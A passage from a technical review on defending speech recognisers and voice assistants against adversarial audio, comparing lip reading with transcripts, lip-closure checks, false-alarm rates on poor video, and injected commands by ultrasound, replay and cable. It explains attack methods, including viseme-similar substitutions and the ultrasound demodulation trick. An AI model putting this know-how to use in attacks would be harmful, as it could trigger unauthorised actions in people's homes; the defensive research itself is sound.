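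Suppose a lip reader gets each word wrong 17% of the time, independently of the others, and the speech recogniser makes no mistakes on genuine speech. All three words of "call the nurse" will match only 57% of the time, because 0.83³ ≈ 0.57. The check has to tolerate some mismatch or it will reject 43% of genuine three-word commands.

The next table shows the calculated effect of different tolerances. It also assumes that a lip-reading mistake never produces the attacker's word. The three-word attack changes "call the nurse" to "open the door", leaving "the" unchanged.

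| Words in the transcript | Words the attack changes | Mismatched words needed for an alarm | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 7.7% | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.5% | 17% |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 1.7% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 7.4% | 19% |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 1.7% | 5% |

An attack that replaces every word of a long command is easy to catch. Attacks on short commands are harder to catch without also rejecting genuine commands. For three-word commands, the more sensitive setting would reject about 15 of 200 genuine commands a day, while the less sensitive one misses most attacks because the transcript and the spoken command share the word "the". Neither setting is much use when the attacker changes one word in ten.

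Some speakers are harder to lip-read than others, so most false alarms would affect the same people. Short commands may also do much worse than 17%. Only about 4% of genuine three-word commands would match completely at the best model's 65% error rate on isolated words.

A device with a fixed list of commands could make the task easier by asking only which command on the list best fits the lips. More generally, the defender could drop the comparison of finished texts and ask how much worse the recogniser's text explains the video than the lip reader's own best guess does. If $v$ is the video, $t$ the recogniser's transcript and $r$ the lip reader's preferred text, the score would be

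$$\log p(r\mid v)-\log p(t\mid v).$$

This measure is near zero when both texts fit the lips about equally well, even if they share few words. It would therefore be less likely to flag a speaker's audio when the lip reader is uncertain, whereas word error rate ignores the lip reader's confidence. Bohacek and Farid, and Li and colleagues, compare finished texts.

### When a fake changes only a few words

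Small changes are also hard to detect in deepfake datasets. *DiMoDif* found that real videos had a lower average normalised edit distance than fakes in all three datasets it examined, but the gap narrowed as the fake portion of the video became shorter.

| Dataset | How much of a fake video is fake | AUC, simple threshold on text distance | AUC, learned comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | All of it | 0.933 | 0.997 |
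| LAV-DF | Parts | 0.778 | 0.998 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | Parts, about half as long on average as in LAV-DF | 0.628 | 0.963 |

Both recognisers produce matching text for most of a partly altered video, and the ordinary errors of lip reading then swamp the few words that differ. In the invented example of one changed word in ten, the AUC works out at 0.69, not far above the 0.628 for AV-Deepfake1M. (The paper measured the 0.628 on validation videos and the 0.963 on the test set, so that row isn't an exact comparison.)

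The learned comparison uses the features that a speech recogniser and a lip reader compute for each video frame, rather than their finished texts. Another network checks these features for disagreement within a short window, so a brief conflict can stand out even when the rest of the sentence agrees. Like C-MIND, this method compares the tracks before summarising them, but its features come from networks trained to recognise words.

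DiMoDif can also give a genuine video a low fake score despite a bad lip-reading result. Some genuine videos had a text distance above 0.8, so a simple threshold would have flagged them. DiMoDif gave these videos average fake scores of only 0.19 on LAV-DF and 0.16 on AV-Deepfake1M.

Unlike the simple threshold, DiMoDif needs labelled fakes for training, and its results depend on which fakes are used. When Koutlis and Papadopoulos, who developed it, trained it on FakeAVCeleb and tested it on validation videos from AV-Deepfake1M, the AUC was 0.54, worse than the simple threshold's result. Training on AV-Deepfake1M, the harder dataset, and testing on FakeAVCeleb gave an AUC of 0.91.

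Real videos with cloned voices were also hard to detect here. In FakeAVCeleb tests across different types of manipulation, DiMoDif scored 0.516 on this group and the simple threshold scored 0.656, close to the 0.69 that Li and colleagues found. All three scores would be explained by the audio and video containing the same words. DiMoDif's score suggests that it hadn't learned to use the opening silence, which ought to have made these fakes easy to detect.

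Koutlis and Papadopoulos also collected 204 videos from the internet, 129 of them fake. DiMoDif's average precision on these videos was 0.82. Average precision is the share of flagged videos that are fake, averaged over possible thresholds. A random ranking would score about 0.63, the share of fakes in the collection.

### Keeping the recognisers apart

DiMoDif uses two recognisers, one that receives only the audio and one that receives only the video. Replacing the lip reader with an audio-visual speech recognition (AVSR) model would reduce transcription errors, but it would also hide conflicts between the tracks, because an AVSR model uses one track to fill in what is unclear in the other. This helps in a noisy room, but when the lip movements are unclear, the model would fill them in from the attacker's audio.

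Suppose a model has to choose between "open" and "call". From the perturbed sound, it gives "open" a probability of 0.9 and "call" 0.1. From the lips, it gives "open" 0.2 and "call" 0.8. If the model multiplies the two sets of probabilities, "open" gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "call" gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. After rescaling so that they add up to 1, "open" has a probability of 0.69. The audio and audio-visual transcripts would then both read "open", so a defender comparing them would find no mismatch, although the model would have chosen "call" from the lips alone.

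People combine sight and hearing in a similar way. In the McGurk effect, which *DiMoDif* cites, seeing lip movements that don't match the audio changes the sound a listener believes they heard.

The speech recogniser and the lip reader can be trained together, as long as the lip reader receives no sound and no information about the transcript when it processes a clip. AV-HuBERT was trained on sound and video together, and a version of DiMoDif built on its features reached an AUC of 0.994 on FakeAVCeleb, compared with 0.997 for the version with separate recognisers.

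Bohacek and Farid, Li and colleagues, and Koutlis and Papadopoulos all tested the comparison on deepfakes and not on adversarial audio, so their AUCs are not detection rates for that attack. Adversarial audio could be easier to detect, because it leaves the mouth genuine and may replace the whole sentence, or harder, because some of the deepfakes were detectable from their badly drawn mouths.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take ordinary talking-head videos, perturb the sound until a recogniser transcribed it as chosen sentences, and compare those sentences with a lip reader's output. They should test targets ranging from unrelated commands to single changed words, and report results for each at a fixed false alarm rate. The only change a learned comparison such as DiMoDif's would need is to take its audio features from the recogniser under attack.

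### Three attacks, measured three ways

The size of a mismatch depends on what the program counts. The three example attacks below assume that the lip reader makes no mistakes.

| Words on the lips | Attacker's transcript | Word error rate | Letter distance | Viseme distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| call the nurse | open the door | 67% | 56% | 65% |
| please leave the front door locked tonight | please leave the front door open tonight | 14% | 7% | 12% |
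| pay Matt fifteen pounds | pay Pat fifty pounds | 50% | 16% | 3% |

The word error rate counts changed words. In the first attack, two of three differ, and in the second, one of seven.

The letter distance uses DiMoDif's formula and counts spaces as characters. "Call the nurse" has 14 characters and "open the door" has 13. The longest sequence they share in the same order has six characters: the word "the", the spaces on either side of it, and an r. That leaves 8 characters to delete from the first text and 7 to insert from the second, so the distance is 15 edits ÷ 27 characters, or 56%. In the second attack, only "locked" and "open" differ. They share an o and an e, so the distance is 6 edits ÷ 82 characters, or 7%.

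For the last column, the program converts each sentence to speech sounds, using American pronunciation. Following Jain and Harte, it treats p, b and m as one viseme and t, d and n as another. It treats all other sounds as distinct. A fuller list would merge more sounds and could lower the figures. "Call the nurse" has 8 sounds and "open the door" has 9. Three of them match in order (the two sounds of "the", and the n of "nurse" with the d of "door"), leaving 11 edits over 17 total sounds.

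The first attack stands out by any measure. The second reverses the meaning of the instruction, but by any measure it is close to a lip reader's normal error. A comparison of the whole sentence will probably miss it, but a comparison focused on the moment of the changed word might catch it, because "open" requires the lips to close and "locked" doesn't.

The third attack changes half the words, so a simple word count makes it look much more suspicious than the second. But it is almost invisible on the lips, because the two names have the same visemes. The only other difference is the final n of "fifteen", which the speaker makes mostly with the tongue. One extra viseme among 31 gives a distance of 3%.

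Even the word error rate may not help the defender when two phrases look nearly alike on the lips. The lip reader tends to choose the phrase that appeared more often in its training data, so it might read the genuine instruction as the attacker's "pay Pat fifty pounds". The check would then pass the attacked transcript and flag the correct one.

An attacker who can alter only the sound could exploit this without knowing anything about the lip reader's parameters. The attacker would choose, from the texts that serve their purpose, the one whose visemes are closest to those of the words being spoken. The probability score suggested above wouldn't help, since the video fits both texts.

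The attacker can't choose what the person says, so a check that worked would limit the attacker to commands that look similar on the lips. No dangerous command looks much like "call the nurse", for example. The obvious risk is that a name or an amount could be swapped for one that looks similar. A payment system could reduce this risk by asking the user to confirm names and amounts on a screen, whether or not the lips appear to match the transcript.

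### Sounds that close the lips

Checking a few sounds can sometimes replace lip reading a whole sentence. Agarwal and colleagues looked only at m, b and p, because speakers have to close their lips for these sounds however loudly or emphatically they talk. Their test checks six video frames, or 0.2 seconds, around the start of each of these sounds. If the mouth is open in all six, the audio and video conflict.

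A person first judged the frames. In genuine videos, the lips closed for 99.7% of 1,582 such sounds. The next table gives the results for lip-sync deepfakes made in different ways.

| Videos | Number of m, b and p sounds | Lips closed as expected | Mismatches per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1,582 | 99.7% | 0.001 |
| Mouth generated from new audio | 2,323 | 76.8% | 0.15 |
| Longer passages generated from text | 166 | 18.7% | 0.43 |
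| Short phrases generated from text | 57 | 70.2% | 0.11 |
| Four fakes found online | 66 | 90.9% | 0.05 |

One mismatch is strong evidence of a fake, since mismatches almost never happen in genuine videos. But a mismatch can take time to appear, because people in the genuine videos produced about 0.7 of these sounds per second, and most generated mouths formed most of them correctly. With 30 seconds of video, manual checking caught about 97% of the short-phrase fakes and 98% of those made from new audio, while misclassifying 4% of genuine videos.

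If mismatches occur at random, the published rates imply that in one second of video, only about 14% of clips with a mouth generated from new audio and about 10% of the short-phrase clips would contain at least one. The same calculation for 30 seconds gives 99% and 96%, close to what Agarwal and colleagues measured. Newer generators still make this mistake, and *PIA* (2025), a paper on another deepfake detector, notes that lip closure in lip-sync fakes often doesn't fit the sound.

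Agarwal and colleagues also automated the judgement in two ways. One method measures brightness along a vertical line through the mouth, where teeth show up as peaks and the dark space behind them as dips. The other is a neural network trained on videos of Barack Obama. Over 30 seconds, each misclassified 6.6% of genuine videos as fake. The brightness method caught 92.8% of the short-phrase fakes, but the network caught 81.0%, probably because those videos showed people other than Obama.

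Poor picture quality made it harder to tell open lips from closed ones. After strong recompression, the brightness method judged 90% of mouths correctly and the network 88%. When the researchers halved the resolution and enlarged the picture again, the brightness method judged 84% correctly and the network 90%. Blurring tends to hide a small gap between the lips, so the test judges an open mouth to be closed and misses a conflict with the transcript.

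The same idea could work against adversarial audio, using the recogniser's transcript as the list of sounds. Here the mouth movements are genuine but the transcript is wrong, so any match would be a coincidence. If the lips close 0.7 times a second, a randomly placed 0.2-second window has about a 13% chance of containing the start of a closure. A p in an unrelated transcript would therefore coincide with open lips about 87% of the time. By this estimate, at least one conflict would appear in about 46% of one-second commands and 92% of four-second ones. People also close their mouths when they pause, which would lower both figures.

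About half of all one-second clips would contain no m, b or p, so the test can't check them. It also passes "pay Pat fifty pounds", because the lips close at the right moment for every p.

Agarwal and colleagues designed their procedure to detect deepfakes, and some of its steps would need to change for adversarial audio. They corrected the automatic transcripts by hand, which in an attack on a recogniser would remove the text that the defender needs to check. They then used a program to find when each sound occurs in the audio. If adversarial audio makes the recogniser output "open", the audio may contain no p sound to find. The defender would have to take the timing from the frames in which the recogniser outputs each letter, and that timing may be rough.

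The remaining step is to search for the best overall alignment of sound and video. Agarwal and colleagues shifted the sound by up to a second either way and kept the shift that gave the most correct lip closures. For the fakes found online, this raised correct closures from 45.5% to 90.9%. But a short command may contain only one sound that requires closed lips, and with two seconds to search, the program will often find closed lips somewhere. A device that records its own sound and video could measure the delay between them in advance and skip the search.

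## False alarms on poor video: calls, dim light and turned heads

A lip check needs a clear view of the mouth, which video often lacks on a weak connection or in a dark room. No published study seems to have measured how poor video affects a lip check for adversarial audio. The available evidence is indirect and comes from research on deepfakes, dubbing and lip reading.

False alarm rates from that research apply to speech recognition better than detection rates do, because false alarms occur only on genuine recordings. Video of a person talking in a dark room is the same whichever attack the system is meant to detect.

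### LipFD and the WeChat test

LipFD, which *Lips Are Lying* introduced in 2024, detects videos with a regenerated mouth. It combines several video frames and a spectrogram of the matching sound into one image. The spectrogram shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. One network checks this image for mismatches between sound and lips. LipFD also crops every frame to three sizes, showing roughly the head, face and lips, and a second network examines the crops. A third part gives each crop a weight, and the final decision uses the weighted average. Training shifts weight from the head crop to the areas that a forger is more likely to have changed.

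The developers trained LipFD on Wav2Lip fakes. On their main test set, it flagged 4% of genuine videos and missed 4% of fakes. For a test with fakes from another generator, TalkLip, the results table gives a false alarm rate of 34%, with 4% of fakes missed. A new generator changes the fakes, so it shouldn't affect how many genuine videos the detector flags. Either this test used different genuine videos or the table's two error columns are swapped. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, in *The DeepSpeak Dataset*, later ran the released model on the same kind of test data the developers had used. It misjudged 2.1% of genuine videos and 30.9% of fakes, which fits swapped columns better.

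For the video-call test, LipFD's developers used an Android phone whose network delay they could control. They recorded one-minute videos in English and Chinese, both in WeChat calls and from streaming media, and cut them into five-second clips. Preprocessing expanded the set tenfold, but each video still provides only 12 separate clips.

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of up to 90.2% in real-world scenarios and gives WeChat calls as the example. In the detailed results, that figure is for English streaming video, and the highest accuracy for calls was 81.7%.

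For this test, the paper gives only accuracy, which counts false alarms and missed fakes together. The table adds the highest false alarm rate possible for each result, assuming half the clips were genuine. The true rate could be as low as zero.

| Language and network delay | Accuracy, calls | Highest possible false alarm rate, calls | Accuracy, streaming | Highest possible false alarm rate, streaming |
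|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 100 ms | 81.7% | 37% | 90.2% | 20% |
| English, 200 ms | 71.3% | 57% | 82.2% | 36% |
| English, 500 ms | 52.9% | 94% | 61.0% | 78% |
| Chinese, 100 ms | 72.5% | 55% | 74.4% | 51% |

The developers attribute the weaker results on calls to sound lagging further behind the picture as the delay grows. They say streaming mostly loses picture quality and keeps the two tracks in sync. But accuracy fell by 29 percentage points in both settings as the delay rose from 100 to 500 milliseconds, so a worsening picture is the simpler explanation for that fall. Lag could still explain why accuracy in English was 8 to 11 points lower on calls than on streaming at each delay.

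Another of the paper's experiments suggests that LipFD relies mainly on how the mouth looks. When the developers removed the network that compares the sound with the frames, accuracy on the main test set fell only from 95.3% to 95.1%. Without the network that examines the crops, it fell to 72.5%. If LipFD does rely mainly on appearance, blur would hide the traces of a fake and make LipFD miss it, whereas lag would make genuine calls look suspicious. Anyone deciding whether to use the detector on calls would need to know which error is more common.

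Barrington and colleagues do report the two errors separately. Their genuine videos come from 500 people who recorded themselves on their own equipment, in the style of a video call. The fakes include face swaps and animated photographs as well as regenerated mouths.

| Version of LipFD | Genuine videos flagged | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Released version, trained further on DeepSpeak | 71.8% | 96.6% |
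| Trained only on DeepSpeak | 28.2% | 77.1% |

The released version has a low false alarm rate because it accepts nearly every video. Further training made it flag nearly every video instead. Bohacek and Farid's transcript comparison flagged 34.5% of the genuine videos in this set and 67.9% of the fakes, which is no better than the last version in the table.

### How a bad frame becomes a bad score

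Most lip checks prepare the video in similar ways. *Candor-LR* (Jain, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps used on 1,656 recorded video calls. A face detector examines each frame and accepts a face only at 80% confidence or higher. Another program marks 68 points on the face, and the points around the mouth determine where to crop. The pipeline averages the positions over three frames so that the crop doesn't shake, then resizes the crop to 96 by 96 pixels at 25 frames a second.

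The original calls were only 320 by 240 pixels. If a face is 100 pixels wide, the mouth crop might be 50 pixels across, and enlarging it to 96 pixels adds no detail. A gap between the lips that is smaller than a pixel in the original is still missing from the enlarged picture.

In dim light, a camera uses a longer exposure, which blurs moving lips, and amplifies the signal from its sensor, which adds noise. The face detector may miss the face altogether. If it finds the face, the points marked on it may still shift from frame to frame, which moves the crop and makes a still mouth seem to move.

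When a speaker turns away from the camera, the mouth looks narrower. If the mouth were flat, a 60° turn would halve its apparent width, since the cosine of 60° is 0.5, but leave its height unchanged. The ratio of the mouth's height to its width would therefore double, even though the speaker is saying the same thing. But real lips curve around the teeth, and the far corner can disappear.

A covered mouth is harder to detect because the face detector may still succeed. It can recognise the eyes and forehead, estimate where the mouth should be and crop an image of a hand or a mug. The next network will then turn that image into numbers as if it showed a mouth.

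*AV-Lip-Sync+* (Shahzad, Hashmi and colleagues, 2023) presents a deepfake detector that runs AV-HuBERT once on the lips without the sound and once on the sound without the lips, giving two lists of 768 numbers for every frame. The detector subtracts one list from the other and ignores the signs, so large results mean a poor match. In an invented example with two numbers per list, sound at (3, 1) and a clear mouth at (3, 2) differ by (0, 1). If a hand covers the mouth and its list becomes (0, 0), the difference is (3, 1), which looks like a fake.

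A classifier makes the final decision and could learn to ignore hands if its training data included enough of them. But Shahzad and colleagues used two datasets that contain only frontal faces, and the title of the 2025 journal version limits the method to "frontal face videos".

Low frame rates remove information before the video reaches any network. Suppose the lips close for 80 milliseconds to make a p. At 25 frames a second, a frame arrives every 40 milliseconds, so the closure appears in two frames. At 10 frames a second, it appears in one frame 80% of the time and otherwise in none. At 5 frames a second, it is missing 60% of the time. Repeating frames to get back to 25 a second makes the mouth freeze and jump, and it cannot restore the lost closure.

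Transmission delay matters only when it affects sound and picture differently. SyncNet searches for the best offset, so it tolerates a constant gap, but its confidence falls if the gap changes during a clip. Suppose the distance between sound and mouth is 6.5 at the true offset and 12.8 at every other offset, for a synchronisation confidence of 6.3. If the sound slips by five frames halfway through, half the windows match at one offset and half at another. The mean distance at each of these offsets is (6.5 + 12.8) ÷ 2 = 9.65, and the confidence falls to 12.8 − 9.65 = 3.15. With the threshold of 4.5 from the earlier invented example, the detector would flag a genuine call after one network disruption.

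Even in a perfect recording, the lips start moving before the sound because people shape them in advance. *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios* (2026) cites research in which mouth movement preceded the sound by about 100 to 300 milliseconds. A network trained on real speech can learn this pattern, but a simple rule that requires the mouth to open exactly when the sound begins would flag ordinary speech.

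### Measured effects of light, blur and angle

She and colleagues, three of whom had worked on LipFD, retested it on damaged copies of its own dataset. They compared it with their newer detector, LipDA, which looks for mismatches between lip and head movements. On undamaged videos, LipFD had an AUC of 0.96 and LipDA more than 0.99. The table gives the AUCs at the third of five damage levels.

| Damage to the video | LipFD | LipDA |
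|---|---|---|
| Blocks over parts of the picture | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Pixelation | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.52 | 0.99 |

Blur and noise, which dim light is likely to cause, reduced LipFD's performance almost to chance. LipDA's performance barely changed, probably because it tracks the head using the positions of points on the face instead of fine texture. This robustness is encouraging for deepfake detection but wouldn't help against adversarial audio, where both the lips and the head are genuine. LipDA also does worse when speakers keep still, look down for a long time or have their faces covered. Its accuracy rises with the length of the video up to about eight seconds, which is much longer than most spoken commands.

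These figures are a limited guide to real rooms. Reduced contrast reproduces only part of the effect of darkness on video, and blocks over parts of the picture poorly simulate a hand over the whole mouth. The AUC also can't show whether a change in lighting would cause more false alarms at a fixed threshold.

Systems that identify who is speaking offer a partial remedy. *Ensembling Synchronisation-based and Face-Voice Association Paradigms for Robust Active Speaker Detection* (2025) used recordings from cameras worn on the body or head, and grouped the faces by picture quality, including blur, poor light and covered faces. It compared synchronisation with matching voices to faces. Voice matching could cope with brief visual faults because it needed only a few good frames. A synchronisation check can't rely on isolated frames because they don't show how the mouth moves. However, voice matching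 wouldn't reveal adversarial audio, in which the voice is the speaker's own, or a splice from another recording of the same person.

Lip-reading models do much worse on real calls than on prepared talks. Jain and colleagues tested four existing models on the TED talks in LRS3 and the calls in Candor-LR.

| Lip reader | Word error rate, TED talks | Word error rate, video calls |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-AVSR, larger version | 19.1% | 70.5% |
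| Auto-AVSR, smaller version | 24.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama-AVSR | 26.2% | 111.3% |
| AV-HuBERT | 28.7% | 78.4% |

A word error rate can exceed 100% because invented words also count as errors. Training AV-HuBERT on 713 hours of these calls reduced its word error rate only to 69.6%. Poor video is one reason, but people in conversation also speak less clearly, turn their heads and choose less predictable words. Another speech recogniser produced the reference transcripts, so some of the counted errors may be mistakes in those transcripts.

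Even so, error rates this high would make a transcript check impractical. With the 17% error rate assumed earlier, an alarm at two mismatched words would reject 7.7% of genuine three-word commands. With a 70% error rate, it would reject 78%, again assuming that errors are independent. The speech recogniser's own mistakes would cause more false alarms. From sound alone, the models got about 1% to 2% of words wrong on the talks and 17% to 24% on the calls.

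An older comparison shows a similar gap between clean and realistic video. In *Speaker Inconsistency Detection in Tampered Video* (2018), Korshunov and Marcel replaced the soundtrack of each genuine video with speech from five other people in turn. They measured 42 distances between points on the mouth, combined these with audio features and tried several classifiers. The best was an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of what came before.

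The reported metric is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false alarm rate equals the share of altered videos that pass. Unlike accuracy, it gives both error rates directly.

| Dataset | Recording conditions | Genuine training video | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRID | People facing the camera, short fixed sentences | 14 hours | 14.1% |
| VidTIMIT | People facing the camera, short prepared sentences | 15 minutes | 24.7% |
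| AMI | Informal meetings, some covered mouths and voices in the background | 3.8 hours | 33.9% |

Korshunov and Marcel attribute the good result on GRID mainly to its much larger training set. Training set size can't explain why AMI did worse than VidTIMIT, since AMI had about 15 times as much training video and its clips were longer. AMI's difficult recording conditions are a plausible reason. On all three datasets, the classifier's error on its training data was below 2%, so it had also memorised much of that data.

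Head angle is the biggest gap in the evidence. The AMI meetings contain many faces in profile, but Korshunov and Marcel analysed only frontal faces because mouth measurements are so different from the side. In an earlier test, SyncNet's score changed markedly when researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees, but that tilts the mouth without hiding any of it. The 2018 comparison and AV-Lip-Sync+ both used frontal faces, so their results can't be used to estimate how many genuine commands a device would refuse from someone turned away from the camera.

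### Genuine speech that doesn't match the face

Speech and visible lip movement can fail to match even in clear video. If the camera shows a child on the sofa while a parent calls out a command from the hall, the microphone picks up speech that the visible mouth didn't produce. A lip check can't distinguish this from a command played by a hidden loudspeaker. Whether to accept the command depends on who may give commands out of view, and better lip reading can't settle that.

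Dubbed films have the same mismatch between sound and lips as spliced audio, and so do conference calls in which an interpreter's voice plays over the speaker's picture. The mismatch is normal in such videos, so a detector used with a captioning program could mistake a harmless mismatch for an attack.

People with atypical speech or facial movement have a more serious problem, because the mismatch may occur every time they speak. Facial paralysis can stop the lips from closing fully for a p or b. Someone who talks through a speech-generating device may not move their mouth at all. None of the tests described so far reports separate results for these groups. An average false alarm rate of 1% could mean that everyone has to repeat one command in a hundred, or that the device rejects every command from one person in a hundred.

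Language can have a similar effect. LipFD was 9 points less accurate in Chinese than in English on calls with the shortest delay, and 16 points less accurate on streaming video. Its developers attribute this to differences in pronunciation and intonation. The recordings were too short to separate the effect of language from that of the particular speakers, but LipFD had been trained on English talks.

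A device could learn how each regular user's lips normally move with their voice and compare new commands with that pattern. This would help someone whose lips never close fully, but it would do little for a user whose mouth doesn't move, because their mouth would look the same if the speech came from a loudspeaker.

### Why most alarms would be false

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary speech, so even a small false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Write $\pi$ for the share of utterances that are attacks, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate. Then

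$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

C-MIND, the detector that Zong and colleagues built, caught 95.9% of same-speaker splices and flagged 0.94% of genuine clips. If one utterance in 10,000 is an attack, a million utterances contain 100 attacks, and the detector catches about 96 of them. It also flags 0.94% of the other 999,900 utterances, or about 9,400 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is a real attack.

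Those rates come from clear video of TED talks. The confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.7%, so between one alarm in about 30 and one in about 280 would be real. The share would be far smaller for the SyncNet baseline in the same study, which flagged three-quarters of genuine clips.

For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one in 10,400 genuine utterances. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector is that good would take about 31,000 genuine recordings with no false alarms. The test sets described so far are much too small, and the recordings would have to include dark rooms and turned heads, as in real use.

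Asking the user to repeat a flagged command could help. If the errors on the two attempts were independent, only about 88 of the 9,400 false alarms would recur. If the attacker also tried twice, the system would flag 92 of the 100 attacks both times, so about half of the repeated alarms would be real. But the errors may not be independent, because a dark room is usually still dark ten seconds later. If half of the false alarms recurred, 4,700 would remain, and about one repeated alarm in 50 would be real.

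### When the camera can't see the mouth

A check that can only return "match" or "mismatch" has to guess when the mouth isn't visible. A better design adds a third result, "can't tell", for frames that are too dark or blurred, or in which the speaker's head is turned too far away. The device then needs a rule for handling commands that get this result.

| Rule | Effect on genuine users | What an attacker can do |
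|---|---|---|
| Accept the command | No inconvenience | Attack when the mouth is hidden |
| Reject it | No voice control in the dark or with a covered face | Block the camera to disable voice control |
| Ask the user to face the camera and repeat it | A short delay, though it fails if the user can't move or the room stays dark | Play the command again, with more risk that the user notices |
| Use another sensor or ask for confirmation on a phone | Extra equipment or an extra step | Attack the other sensor or the phone |

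If the device accepts commands when the camera can't see the mouth, an attacker with a hidden loudspeaker can wait until the user turns round or leaves the room, and the detection rate then falls to zero. Accepting these commands seems reasonable only if attacks come at random moments. Suppose the camera can see the mouth 90% of the time and the check catches 95.9% of attacks when it can. The device would then catch 0.9 × 95.9%, or about 86%, of randomly timed attacks.

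In a home with voice-controlled lights, the attacker might not have to wait for darkness. Many owners would let a device switch off the lights without checking anyone's lips, because the command seems harmless. A hidden loudspeaker could play "turn off the lights" and then, once the room is dark, "open the door". If the device accepts commands whenever it can't detect a mouth, it would accept the second command too.

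The same rule is even easier to exploit in an uploaded recording. The attacker can blur the video, lower its frame rate or crop out the speaker's chin until the video is too poor to check, without having to fake convincing lip movements. A service that accepts such files would have to treat poor video as missing evidence and establish who said what by other means.

Rejecting every utterance without a clear view of the mouth closes that gap, but it also blocks many genuine commands. If the mouth is hidden in 10% of genuine utterances, the device refuses about 100,000 of every million, more than ten times the number of false alarms in the earlier calculation. People who wear face coverings would lose voice control, and someone could disable it for everyone by putting tape over the lens.

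A device's response to poor video could depend on the command. It could play music without a clear view of the user's face but ask the user to face the camera before it opens a door. If nobody responds, the device drops the command, which stops an attack played through a loudspeaker in an empty room. The prompt would also alert a user who is present to a command they never gave. If the user can't face the camera, the device could ask for a code on a phone or use a sensor that doesn't depend on light, such as one that detects lip movement from reflected sound.

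## Injected voice commands: checking that a person present is speaking

When a hidden loudspeaker plays "open the door" in a quiet room, a device only needs to establish that nobody there was speaking to detect the attack. This is simpler than checking whether the words match someone's lip movements, and sensors other than a camera can help.

### Commands with no speaker

The easiest way to inject a command is to play it aloud. Liu, Kapadia and Williamson (2023), in *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio*, recount two cases that involved no special equipment. In one, a 2017 Burger King advert included the words "OK, Google. What is the Whopper burger?", and Google Home speakers and Android phones read out Wikipedia's description. In the other, a television presenter's joke caused Amazon Echo devices in viewers' homes to try to order a $160 dollhouse.

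An attacker can replay a recording of the owner's voice, taken from social media or a spam call. In *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker can also take remote control of a television or phone in the owner's home and play the recording through it, so nobody has to enter the building.

Ultrasound makes the attack silent. People can't hear frequencies above about 20 kHz, but many microphones pick them up and slightly distort them. Suppose $m(t)$ is a recorded command, and the attacker uses it to vary the strength of a 30 kHz tone. With $f_c$ as the frequency of the tone, the loudspeaker plays

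$$s(t)=[1+m(t)]\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

A perfect microphone would output only a copy of $s$, and the device's filters would remove it. A real microphone adds a small amount of $s^2$, which is

$$s^2=\tfrac12[1+m(t)]^2+\tfrac12[1+m(t)]^2\cos(4\pi f_c t).$$

The last term lies around 60 kHz, so the filters remove it too. But the first term expands to $\tfrac12+m(t)+\tfrac12m(t)^2$, which contains the command at its original, audible frequencies. The recogniser therefore receives a slightly distorted version of the spoken command, even though nobody in the room could hear it.

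*DolphinAtack* (2017) used this effect to challenge the assumption that an alert user would notice a spoken attack. Xu and colleagues list a range of 1.65 metres for that attack and 10 metres for another ultrasonic attack. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports high success rates from more than three metres away on an Android phone and more than two metres away on an Amazon Echo. Xu and colleagues also cite a demonstration in which laser light of varying strength carried commands to a microphone from over 100 metres away.

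Electrical injection bypasses the microphone. In *GhostTalk*, Wang, Guo and Yan (2022) modified a charging cable that also carries headphone signals. They varied the voltage on the microphone wire to make the phone record speech that had never existed as sound. The cable could also imitate a press of the headphone button, which opens the voice assistant without a wake phrase or the owner's voice. The researchers report that the attack worked on all nine phone models they tried.

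They assume the owner isn't using the phone at the time and give the example of a phone charging in a handbag, where a camera would capture nothing.

### Linking a voice to a face

Active speaker detection determines which visible person, if any, is producing the speech in a recording. Sound alone can show that someone is talking but not who, and a person whose mouth is moving may be eating or grinning. A detector therefore checks whether the sound matches each person's facial movements.

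*Push-Pull* tested the security of TalkNet, a widely used detector. TalkNet receives a series of face images and the matching sound, and encodes each separately. One part of the network then relates the two, and another models how they change over time. For each video frame, TalkNet outputs the probability that the person is speaking.

The researchers gave the attacker full access to TalkNet's parameters and used projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeats BIM's small steps from several random starting points and keeps the best result. They measured performance by mean average precision, which is high when the detector ranks frames where the visible person is speaking above the others.

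| What the attacker changed | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Sound | 99% |
| Picture | 77% |
| Sound and picture | 65.2% |

The starting figure is perfect because the researchers attacked only clips that TalkNet had already judged correctly, 450 in total. TalkNet scored 92.58% on the full evaluation set of 8,015 clips. Half of the 450 clips showed a person speaking, so guessing would score roughly 50%. The joint attack removed most of TalkNet's advantage over guessing. The changes had almost no effect when the attacker computed them on a slightly different version of the network.

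The result for sound is encouraging, since an attacker with a hidden loudspeaker can't alter the camera's picture. But the audio changes were extremely small. If the sound samples run from −1 to 1, as is common, the limit was 0.05% of full volume, about one-sixteenth of the smallest audio limit that Ma and colleagues used against AVSR. The test doesn't rule out that louder changes might do more damage.

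The changes to the picture were also tiny. Five volunteers who tried to match attacked and original clips to a reference were right 53% of the time, close to chance. The changes were probably limited to half a brightness level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary video files store only whole levels, so an attacker might need to change the pixel values inside the program, after it has decoded the video.

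*Push-Pull* also combines two kinds of error in its published figures. The attack made speaking people look silent and silent people look as if they were speaking. The first error causes the device to refuse a genuine command, and only the second lets an injected one through.

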